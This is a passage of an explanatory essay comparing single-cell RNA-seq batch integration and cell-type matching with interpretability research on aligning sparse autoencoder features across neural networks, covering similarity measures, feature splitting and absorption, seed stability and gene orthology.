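# What single-cell data integration teaches about aligning concepts across neural networks

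## The two matching problems: cells across experiments, features across networks

Single-cell data integration is a family of computational methods for combining measurements of individual cells from different experiments, laboratories or species so that cells of the same type are grouped together regardless of source. Biologists have worked on it for about a decade. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks, has a similar problem. For example, a researcher finds a pattern of activity in one language model that occurs with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and wants to know whether a second model has it too, or whether the first would develop it again if retrained. In both fields, researchers have two large tables of numbers from separate sources and must decide which items in one correspond to which items in the other, and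 which have no match.

Existing comparisons between the two fields tend to apply ideas from neural networks to cells. *The cell as a token* (Gilpin, 2025) uses findings about language models to suggest better ways of analysing cells, likening genes to letters, cells to words and tissues to chapters. No published study appears to apply single-cell integration as a whole to neural networks, though both fields use some of the same mathematics.

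### What a single-cell experiment produces

Nearly every cell in a body has the same genes, but cells differ in which ones they use. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into molecules of messenger RNA (mRNA). Counting these molecules for each gene gives a snapshot of the cell's state.

*Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) describes how single-cell RNA sequencing produces the counts. The laboratory digests a piece of tissue to separate its cells, then isolates them in wells on a plate or in microscopic droplets. Chemicals in each well or droplet break the cell open, capture its mRNA and copy it into DNA. Each copy gets a barcode, a short sequence specific to that well or droplet. The laboratory can then pool all the material and sequence it together, because the barcode identifies the cell each copy came from.

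The result is a table with one row per barcode, one column per gene and a molecule count in every entry. A human dataset can have up to 25,000 columns, many of them mostly zeros. Some zeros mean that the cell did not use the gene, and others, called dropouts, mean that the chemistry missed molecules that were there. A row doesn't always represent one cell, because some droplets catch two cells and many catch none. Two identical cells can also give different total counts, so analysts rescale the rows before comparing them. They usually keep only the 1,000 to 5,000 genes that vary most.

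No column in this table gives the cell's type. According to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, researchers typically select the variable genes, compress the table to fewer dimensions, cluster the cells, and then use known marker genes to link each cluster to a type that biologists described by older methods. A cell type in this sense is a group of rows with similar profiles. The clusters often agree with the classical types or subdivide them. When they don't, some researchers merge or split clusters until they fit, and others treat the clusters as the real types, especially in the brain, where the classical list of types was always incomplete.

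### Why two laboratories get different tables

A second laboratory that measures the same tissue will not get the same numbers. Tran, Ang and colleagues (2020), in *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, trace this to differences in capture time, staff, reagent lots, equipment and sequencing technology. A *batch* is a set of cells measured together under the same conditions, and a *batch effect* is a difference between batches caused by how the cells were measured rather than by their biology. For example, if one laboratory's chemistry misses half the molecules of certain genes, all its cells shift in those columns, whatever their type. Tran and colleagues warn that batch effects can also be highly nonlinear, in which case no single shift describes them.

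Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-center cross-platform single-cell RNA sequencing reference dataset*, show how large the effect can be. They sent two cell lines from one donor, a breast cancer line and a line of B lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell), to four centres. The centres used four measuring platforms and produced 20 datasets, some from one line alone and some from mixtures. When the team plotted all the cells together without correction, the cells clustered by dataset and not by cell type. An analyst who treated each cluster as a cell type would have counted far too many types. The centres also grew the cells themselves, so some of the shift may be biological. Luecken and Theis note more generally that handling can alter the measurement of a cell's mRNA or the mRNA itself.

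*Integration* places cells from several batches in one representation where cells of the same type lie together. It lets researchers combine small studies into an atlas, or check whether a cell population found in one hospital's patients also appears in another's. Batches usually contain different cell types, or the same types in different proportions. If they didn't, the task would be fairly easy, because the average difference between batches would be the batch effect. But if one sample is half tumour and the other has no tumour, the average difference mixes the technical shift with a real difference in composition.

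Integration methods can correct too little or too much. When Chen and colleagues compared samples with large fractions of different cell types, two older correction methods left the batch effects in place, while a popular newer one put cancer cells and lymphocytes in the same cluster. *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* (Li, Lücken and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung atlas that integrated 14 datasets, after which regulatory T cells identified in one of the original studies could no longer be told apart from neighbouring cells.

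Part of the trouble is that biologists have no agreed definition of batch effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and define them more broadly than above, as systematic variation between batches that is irrelevant to the question being studied. Differences between donors should therefore be removed when cataloguing the cell types that all people share, but kept when studying how people differ.

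### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called an *activation vector*, with one number per neuron. A language model has one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

Examining neurons one at a time explains little about a network, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect this results from *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties, or *features*, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers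 usually estimate a feature as such a direction, together with the inputs that activate it.

The most common tool for finding these directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions out of a large set. For an activation vector **x**, Bricken and colleagues write the sum as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

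where **b** is a fixed offset, **d**ᵢ is a direction of length one and fᵢ(**x**) is a number, zero or positive, for how active that direction is on this input. Each learned unit, with its direction and its activations, is a *latent*, and all the latents of one SAE form its *dictionary*. Training penalises two things: the error of the reconstruction and the sum of the activations. The second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any given input.

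An invented example with three neurons and four latents shows the arithmetic. The latents are "San Francisco" with direction (1, 0, 0), "bridges" with (0, 1, 0), "travel writing" with (0, 0, 1), and "Golden Gate Bridge" with (0.6, 0.8, 0). The offset is (0.1, 0, 0.2). On one token of a travel blog the network's activation vector is (3.1, 4.0, 2.2). Subtracting the offset leaves (3, 4, 2), and

(3, 4, 2) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1).

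"Golden Gate Bridge" is active at 5, "travel writing" at 2, and the other two latents are off. The same vector also equals exactly 3 × "San Francisco" plus 4 × "bridges" plus 2 × "travel writing". Those activations add up to 9 instead of 7, so the first version has the lower penalty.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The largest dictionary contained a Golden Gate Bridge latent, which also responded to pictures of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text.

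Many papers call latents "features". The distinction is useful here because a latent is a product of the SAE's training run, which starts from random numbers determined by a *seed*. Two runs that differ only in seed are the closest thing networks have to technical replicates, the repeat measurements biologists use to estimate how much of a difference is noise.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this check by changing only the SAE's seed, keeping the language model, the text and even the order of the text fixed. On a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of the latents in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap. They trained 96 SAEs on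 one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose also set a stricter test, requiring the weights that detect a latent to agree as well as its direction.

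### Two ways to draw the comparison

There are two places to look for the "cell" in a neural network, and they lead to different problems.

*Aligning spaces* means finding a map between two networks' activation spaces. Here an input's activation vector corresponds to a cell, the model to a batch, and neurons to genes. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for measures of similarity between networks, defines its basic object as a matrix whose rows are a model's vectors for a fixed list of inputs. A concept corresponds to a cell type. For example, all the inputs about bridges form a group of rows, and a good map carries one model's bridge group onto the other's. Gilpin cautions that a cell's row depends only on that cell's own counts, whereas a modern language model gives the word "bank" a different vector in every sentence. The counterpart of a cell is therefore a token in its full context.

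*Matching features* means pairing the latents or neurons of two networks. A latent corresponds to a cell or a cluster of cells, the dictionary to the batch, and the latent's activations over a shared set of texts to gene expression. Bricken and colleagues proposed treating a feature as a vector of its activations on a fixed set of data points. They compared two small language models that differed only in seed, each with its own SAE, and found the most similar latent in one dictionary for every latent in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 when they did the same with neurons. *SharedSAE* (2026) also correlates latent activations across models over the same text positions. It keeps positions where only one of the two latents is active, treating them as real disagreement between the models.

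The two versions differ in which side of the table comes ready matched.

| Problem | A row is | A column is | Known from the start | Left to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating cells of one species | a cell | a gene | which columns correspond | which cells correspond |
| Aligning spaces, same texts | a token in context | a neuron | which rows correspond | how the columns relate |
| Matching features | a latent | a position in a shared text | which columns correspond | which latents correspond |

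By this measure, matching features is more like the biologist's problem than aligning spaces is. Two laboratories measure the same genes but don't know which of their cells match. Similarly, when two dictionaries are run over the same text, the text is shared but we don't know which features match. Aligning spaces reverses this, because the coordinates are what don't correspond. Neuron 17 of one model has nothing to do with neuron 17 of another. But matching features only covers what the dictionaries capture. If an SAE leaves a third of the variance unexplained, comparing latents misses anything in that third, while a map between the full spaces still includes it.

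Interpretability researchers have done both kinds of matching on real networks. But the idea that either one is a case of the single-cell problem, and should have the same remedies and failures, is based on argument rather than experiment.

The argument also needs a counterpart for the batch effect. For two SAEs trained on one model's activations, the counterpart is the seed. Nothing else differs, so every difference between the dictionaries is technical. For two different models, what counts as a batch effect depends on the question, as Li and colleagues say of donors. Differences in training data are a nuisance to someone looking for what all language models share, but they are what someone wants to find when asking what a round of extra training added to a model.

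### Where cells and features part ways

A biologist normally cannot measure the same cell twice because, as *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells* explains, most genome-wide methods destroy the cell. Live-seq is an exception because it draws only a little RNA and leaves the cell alive. The review *Micro and nanoscale probes for spatiotemporal cell analysis and manipulation* describes how Live-seq's inventors sampled the same immune cells before and after exposing them to a bacterial molecule. In ordinary work, though, no cell appears in two batches, so matches across batches have to be inferred from similarity. Measuring a neural network doesn't destroy it, so anyone with access to two models can run the same text through both and know for certain which vectors belong together. This removes much of the difficulty in aligning spaces that integration methods exist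 to solve.

Matching is difficult again when the texts are unavailable. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate text embeddings, vectors that represent passages of text, from one model's space to another's without any paired examples. Their motivating case is an attacker who has obtained only a database of vectors. Features are difficult to match even with shared texts, which line up the columns of the two tables but don't show which latent in one network corresponds to which in the other.

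Latents are also estimates, whereas each row in a single-cell table comes from a physical cell, except when a droplet held two cells or none. A latent is part of one way of dividing up the activations, learned in one training run, so it may be absent because of that run rather than the network. If we removed the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent from the invented dictionary above, the remaining three would still reconstruct the activation perfectly. A comparison of dictionaries would then list the bridge as missing, even though the network had not changed.

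Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary can miss concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the dictionary of 34 million. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, and rare elements did not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists other causes of missing latents, including the wrong layer and a badly chosen sparsity penalty.

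Repeating the run helps only partly. Even with nine seeds, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run, and some of these were interpretable. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the latents that fail to recur lie in a region of activation space that the other runs also cover, as if each run had chosen different axes for the same region. These latents also contribute little to reconstructing the activations. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, whereas a missing cluster in a large sample of cells is stronger evidence that a cell type is missing.

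A cell type usually contributes many cells to a dataset, so a few false pairs do little harm if most pairs are correct. A concept may have only one latent, in which case a single false pair makes the whole match wrong. The number of latents per concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, all for the same model. Cell counts depend on sampling too, but a bigger sample adds cells of the same type, whereas a bigger dictionary tends to divide a concept into narrower ones. Aligning spaces avoids this problem, since a researcher can collect as many sentences about San Francisco as the statistics require.

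The last difference is that networks are easier to intervene on than cells. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to code that performs addition. They gave the model a short function that multiplies 1 by 2, held the latent at five times its normal maximum, and prompted the model for the function's output. It answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum. Biologists can intervene on cells too. Perturb-seq experiments turn genes down one at a time and then sequence the cells. But *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* lists the cost of preparing and sequencing the material as a limit on the whole approach, and to save reagents its team targeted most genes in only one way and sampled few cells for each. With two networks, a researcher who suspects that two latents match can increase each one in its own model and see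 whether the outputs change in the same way, which takes a few extra runs of each model.

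## When two cell types, or two features, count as the same

Any method for matching cells or latents needs a rule for when two of them count as the same. Biologists use at least four such rules for cell types, and interpretability researchers use three main ones for latents. The rules usually agree, but a pair can match perfectly under one and not at all under another, so a claim that two networks share a feature means little until we know which rule its author used.

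### Four rules for cell types

Under the most common rule, two groups of cells are the same type if their expression is similar, meaning that their average counts correlate strongly across many genes or that the cells fall into one cluster after integration. This rule requires no prior knowledge of the tissue. *Cell types as species*, which compares how biologists classify cells with how they classify organisms, likens the rule to phenetics, a school of taxonomy that groups organisms by overall resemblance and makes no claim about ancestry. In both cases, variation is often continuous, so someone has to decide where one group ends.

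Shared marker genes are a shortcut for matching cell types. Two clusters count as B lymphocytes if both express genes that biologists already associate with B lymphocytes. But a marker may work in only one part of the body. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* describes a mouse brain atlas in which the classical markers worked well within a specific location but could not identify cell types across the whole brain.

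Under another rule, two populations are the same if they have the same place in a reference nomenclature. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCellAlign*, use a consensus naming scheme for T cells with seven slots, which cover lineage, function, migration, differentiation and contact with antigen. They collected 44 studies that had over seven million cells in total but no shared way of naming T cells. Language models filled in the slots from the text of each paper, leaving a slot empty where the paper gave no evidence. Two populations can therefore get the same name because neither paper described the property that separates them.

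The last rule is homology, or common descent. Arendt, Musser and colleagues (2016), in *The origin and evolution of cell types*, define cell types as evolutionary units. Two cell types in different species are homologous if both descend from one cell type in a common ancestor, however different they look today. A type is a unit because it can evolve its own gene expression programme independently of other types. Arendt and colleagues attribute this ability to a "core regulatory complex" of transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. Descent here means descent over evolutionary time, not the series of cell divisions that produces a cell in an embryo.

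A cell type can have more than one homolog in another species. *Cell type phylogenetics informs the evolutionary origin of echinoderm larval skeletogenic cell* describes a model in which an ancestral cell type splits into two "sister" types. If the split happened in the lineage of only one of two species, a single type in the other species would be homologous to both sisters.

### Similarity without common descent

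Distantly related species can evolve to look alike. The succulent *Euphorbia obesa* and the cactus *Astrophytum asterias*, for example, have nearly the same round body. This is convergent evolution, and it happens to cells too. *Benchmarking strategies for cross-species integration of single-cell RNA sequencing data* warns that similar expression across species may come from convergence, or from concerted evolution, in which different cell types in one body change together.

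It is hard to infer common descent from similarity between cells. Biologists have long argued from anatomy about whether the lung evolved from the gill or from the swim bladder. *Characterization of the Zebrafish Cell Landscape at Single-Cell Resolution* compared cells from all three organs, using genes that mice and zebrafish inherited from a common ancestor. Alveolar type 1 cells, which handle gas exchange in the mouse lung, correlated strongly with the lining of the swim bladder. Other cells from the lung's lining resembled ionocytes, the gill cells that transport ions. If similarity meant common descent, the lung's lining would have two evolutionary origins. That is possible, but we would see the same correlations if lung and gill cells had evolved similar functions independently.

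Markers can mislead in the same way. *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons* points to the regulatory genes *Distal-less* and *Pax6*, which are active in structures that develop from non-homologous layers of the embryo. The opposite error is also possible because, according to *The salamander blastema within the broader context of metazoan regeneration*, a lineage can replace individual genes in a process until its shared origin is hard to see. The review suggests comparing whole networks of regulatory genes, because processes that evolved separately are unlikely to have the same combination of genes with the same interactions.

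Homology, which counts two things as the same only if they descend from a common ancestor, is an awkward rule for neural networks. Two networks trained from different random starting points have no common ancestor, so under a strict homology rule they share no features, and every resemblance between them is convergence. That distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether both models represent the Golden Gate Bridge. One model does descend from another when it is a further-trained copy, because a researcher can trace each neuron through the saved checkpoints. This use of homology is an argument by analogy, not an established method.

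In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of five separately trained GPT-2 models. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the same layer. Under 6% of neurons qualified, so few individual neurons converge, but over 80% of those that qualified at one checkpoint still did at a later one.

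Common descent can also produce false matches. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that. Biologists look for resemblance through shared ancestry, but here it would be a technical artefact, more like a batch effect.

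### Three similarities between latents

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures for two SAEs that read the same layer of the same model. As before, latent *j* has a unit-length direction **d**ⱼ and an activation fⱼ(**x**) on the activation vector **x**.

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

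$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k$$

Co-activation measures whether the latents are active on the same inputs, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs:

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Because activations are never negative, it runs from 0 to 1. Causal similarity compares what happens to the network's output when we remove each latent's contribution. If G is the part of the network between this layer and the output, removing latent *j* changes the output by

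$$\mathbf{e}_j(\mathbf{x}) = G(\mathbf{x} - f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j) - G(\mathbf{x})$$

and the similarity is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{e}_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{e}_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{e}_k\|^2}}$$

Co-activation is the closest of the three to similar gene expression in cells. It is also the easiest to use on two different models, since it only requires running both on the same text, whereas directions from different models lie in different spaces. Some researchers compare written descriptions of latents, which resembles looking up a cell type in a nomenclature.

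Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation put no limits on each other. One can be 1 while the other is 0, even when the latents reconstruct the network's activations exactly. In an invented example that follows their proof, a layer of two neurons represents praise as the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a strength from 1 to 4. Two latents share that direction and divide the range between them, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0.

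| Activation vector | "Mild praise" | "Strong praise" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 0 |
| (1.8, 2.4) | 0 | 3 |
| (2.4, 3.2) | 0 | 4 |

The "mild praise" and "strong praise" latents share the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), so their decoder similarity is 1. Multiplying each activation by this direction reconstructs every vector exactly. The two latents are never active together, so their co-activation is 0. If two dictionaries both contain this pair and we compare only directions, "mild praise" in one dictionary matches "strong praise" in the other just as well as it matches "mild praise".

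In the opposite case, the layer produces the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). One latent has the direction (1, 0), the other has (0, 1), and both have activations 1, 2 and 3, so the reconstruction is again exact. The directions are at right angles, so the decoder similarity is 0, but the co-activation is 14/√(14 × 14) = 1.

The proof shows what exact reconstruction allows, which may differ from what trained SAEs usually do. A penalty on total activation would discourage the second example, because a single latent along the diagonal could represent (2, 2) with a total activation of about 2.8 instead of 4. The penalty does not affect the first example, where only one latent is active at a time. In practice the two measures often agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, among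 pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other.

Causal similarity can disagree with both co-activation and decoder similarity. If the rest of the network were linear, causal similarity would equal the co-activation multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the later layers had transformed them. For example, two latents that are always active together, with directions across two neurons proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), have a decoder similarity of 0.98. If the later layers use only the second neuron, the latents push the output in opposite directions and their causal similarity is −1, even though almost any matching method would pair them. Real networks are not linear, but a test of direction has this weakness whenever two latents mainly share a component that the network doesn't use.

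### Splitting, absorption and the choice of resolution

All three measures compare latents in pairs, but the latents for a concept may not match one to one. Leask and colleagues cite an example of *feature splitting*, in which one latent becomes several in a larger dictionary. A single latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, became three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

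Suvorikova and colleagues model feature splitting with a parent latent whose children keep its direction and divide its inputs among themselves. A child that takes a share *p* of the parent's squared activation has a co-activation of √p with it, so four equal children would each score 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, we would report the parent as missing from a dictionary that contains all of it, split among four latents. Decoder similarity would be 1 for every child, so it is the better guide here, although the children of a real latent rarely keep exactly their parent's direction.

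*Feature absorption* is a less obvious failure. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the "lion" latent also encodes the first letter. The general latent then doesn't activate on that one word.

Absorption changes the direction of the specific latent. Suppose one dictionary has separate, orthogonal directions for the letter feature and the "lion" feature, and the letter feature is twice as strong on the word "lion". In the other dictionary, the "lion" latent absorbs the letter feature, so it points along the sum of the two contributions. The two "lion" latents are active on exactly the same tokens, so their co-activation is 1. But the cosine between them is only 1/√5, or about 0.45, so they would count as different features under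 a test based on direction.

A larger dictionary can also combine features instead of dividing them. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents represents a blue square with two active latents, while a dictionary of nine, with one latent for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the network has only six features.

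Biologists know part of this problem from clustering. Clustering too finely splits one cell type into several groups, and clustering too coarsely merges several types into one. Combining datasets can have the same effect. *New hypotheses of cell type diversity and novelty*, which combines cell atlases from different echinoderm species (the group that includes sea urchins), notes that a cluster from one species' own atlas may be spread over several clusters in the combined one. It treats this as useful because the overlaps can suggest which types are sisters. The T-cell names are similar to the colours and shapes. A scheme with separate slots for lineage and function resembles the dictionary of six, and a list with one entry per combination resembles the dictionary of nine.

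The analogy fails for absorption because clustering usually puts each cell in exactly one group. If an analyst moves the regulatory T cells into their own cluster, everyone understands that the remaining cluster no longer includes them. Latents are supposed to overlap, so if a latent labelled "starts with L" doesn't activate on "lion", nobody would guess that from the label. Analysts often re-cluster cells at a different resolution to fix problems with their groupings, but Leask and colleagues found that changing the size of a dictionary introduces new problems along with finer detail.

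### Whether dictionaries settle on one set of features

Leask and colleagues call units *canonical* if they are unique (every run finds the same ones), complete (none are missing) and atomic (none divide into smaller ones). Their experiments are evidence against SAE latents meeting any of these conditions, though some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. If latents did meet them, deciding whether two latents were the same would be fairly simple.

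The seed comparison by Paulo and Belrose tests uniqueness. Their two Pythia dictionaries had 32,768 latents each and were trained on 8 billion tokens. They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors, the weights that detect each latent. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each, and 42% of latents met this standard. The one-to-one requirement does not explain the low figure, because taking each latent's nearest neighbour gave nearly the same result.

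The figure depends on the type of SAE and on its training. Paulo and Belrose used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the trade-off between stability and variance explained on GPT-2. They called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. About 10% of latents were unstable in their main TopK setting, compared with 0.3% in an SAE of the older type with similar sparsity. However, the older type explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

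More training data makes latents more likely to recur, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstructions were already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

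To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a technique they call *SAE stitching*. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had. Latents tended to add new information when their highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents were below that threshold. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstructions were also much worse on text where that latent was active.

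A second SAE, trained on the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents, tested whether those latents were atomic. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 units and used about four of them to represent each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with E. Given only the descriptions of the units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the units explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition leaves out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

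Some of the latents that fail to recur have clear meanings. One of Paulo and Belrose's was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but it had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 with the latent that the algorithm matched it to in the other dictionary. Most are less interesting. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the latents, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, as in "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", compared with 11% for stable ones.

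Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that two runs could choose different axes for the same region. As an invented example, suppose that part of the network's activity lies in a plane, and one SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Any point in the plane is a sum of two neighbouring directions with positive weights. A second SAE uses 60°, 180° and 300°, which works equally well. The closest directions across the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no directions match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

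Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while latents for those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also captured another run's unstable latents well. This supports the explanation, but the region in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 for the whole layer. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of an arbitrary direction on average, so two runs can share such a region without sharing any particular concept in it. The team also says it hasn't proved that every unstable latent arises this way.

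### From "no counterpart" to "a different concept"

A latent from one network may have no good partner in a second network's dictionary even if the second network has the concept. We can see this in the seed experiments, where both SAEs were trained on the same network. In Paulo and Belrose's pair, 58% of the latents had no partner, so a researcher who took each missing partner to mean a missing concept would have reported about 19,000 differences between the network and itself.

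The argument relies on four premises:

1. The unmatched latent corresponds to something the first network represents.
2. If the second network represents the same thing, its dictionary covers it.
3. The dictionary covers it with a single latent that means neither more nor less.
4. The similarity measure and its threshold would identify that latent.

The first premise is weakest for the latents in question. A latent can have a sensible description without reflecting anything the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and a language model could still write descriptions that predicted well where the latents were active. Very few of those latents recurred across seeds. If an unmatched latent is an artefact of this kind, we can't infer anything about either network from its absence in another dictionary.

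Stitching shows that the second premise often fails, at least for small dictionaries. Even a dictionary of the same size, trained on the same network, can lack a latent as clear as the one for Supreme Court citations.

Splitting, absorption, combined features and a different choice of directions within a shared region all break the third premise. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs will converge on the same latents as data grows if certain conditions hold, including that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same latents and that training reaches one of them. The plane with two equally good sets of directions violates the first of these conditions. Paulo and Belrose blame a failure of the second, because the training objective has many local optima where a run can get stuck. Cell types can break this premise too, since one ancestral type may have split into two sister types,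 but biologists treat that as normal and look for it.

The fourth premise depends on choices that have no agreed standard. Leask and colleagues used thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on exploratory analysis. When Nandan and colleagues lowered their threshold for universal neurons from 0.6 to 0.4, the share that qualified rose from 2.4% to 11.3%. In the "lion" example, the result depends entirely on whether we compare directions or activations.

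When a latent in one network has no match in the other, a careful researcher would check whether a group of latents in the other network together represents the same feature, and would use more than one similarity measure. They would also train a second dictionary on each network as a technical replicate. Mismatches between the networks can count as evidence that the networks differ only if they exceed the mismatches between replicates.

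## Finding common coordinates across species and across architectures

Any measure of similarity needs something that both sides share, such as the genes of one species or a text given to both models. Two species don't have the same genes, so biologists must first decide which genes in one correspond to which genes in the other. For neural networks, the problem ranges from trivial for two SAEs on the same model to severe for vectors from unrelated models that were never run on the same text.

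### Matching genes between species

*Orthologues* are genes in two species that descend from a single gene in their last common ancestor. If neither lineage has duplicated the gene since, the relation is one-to-one and the two versions can share a column. A duplication in one lineage makes it one-to-many, and duplications in both make it many-to-many. Genes that arose from a duplication are *paralogues* of each other.

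The simplest solution is to keep the one-to-one orthologues and drop every other gene. *Construction of a Multitissue Cell Atlas Reveals Cell‐Type‐Specific Regulation* does this to compare cells from humans, monkeys, mice and pigs, using 10,882 genes. That is plenty for four mammals, but the loss grows with evolutionary distance and with every added species, because a gene needs exactly one counterpart in each of them. In *Benchmarking strategies for cross-species integration of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Song and colleagues could use 12,998 such genes to compare human and macaque hearts. Adding mouse left 11,202, adding frog 6,609 and adding zebrafish 4,267, although some genes dropped out because one of the datasets hadn't measured them.

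Genes that lack a one-to-one match between species can be the ones that identify a cell type. *Toward universal cell embeddings* (Rosen, Brbić and colleagues, 2024) reports that a group of claudins, a family of membrane proteins, was among the best markers of ionocytes in frog and zebrafish embryos. None of these had a one-to-one match. Five other claudins did, but they weren't among the top 200 ionocyte genes in either species.

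Tarashansky, Musser and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping single-cell atlases throughout Metazoa unravels cell type evolution*, get round this with SAMap, an algorithm that matches genes and cells together. It starts from a graph that connects each gene to all genes of similar sequence in the other species, with higher weights for closer sequences. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Translate each cell into the other species' genes, estimating each gene's expression as the weighted average of its counterparts.
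2. Combine the original and translated profiles into one set of coordinates, and link cells across species when each lies in the other's neighbourhood.
3. Compute how well the two genes in each connected pair correlate across the linked cells, and use the correlation as the pair's new weight, with negative values set to zero.

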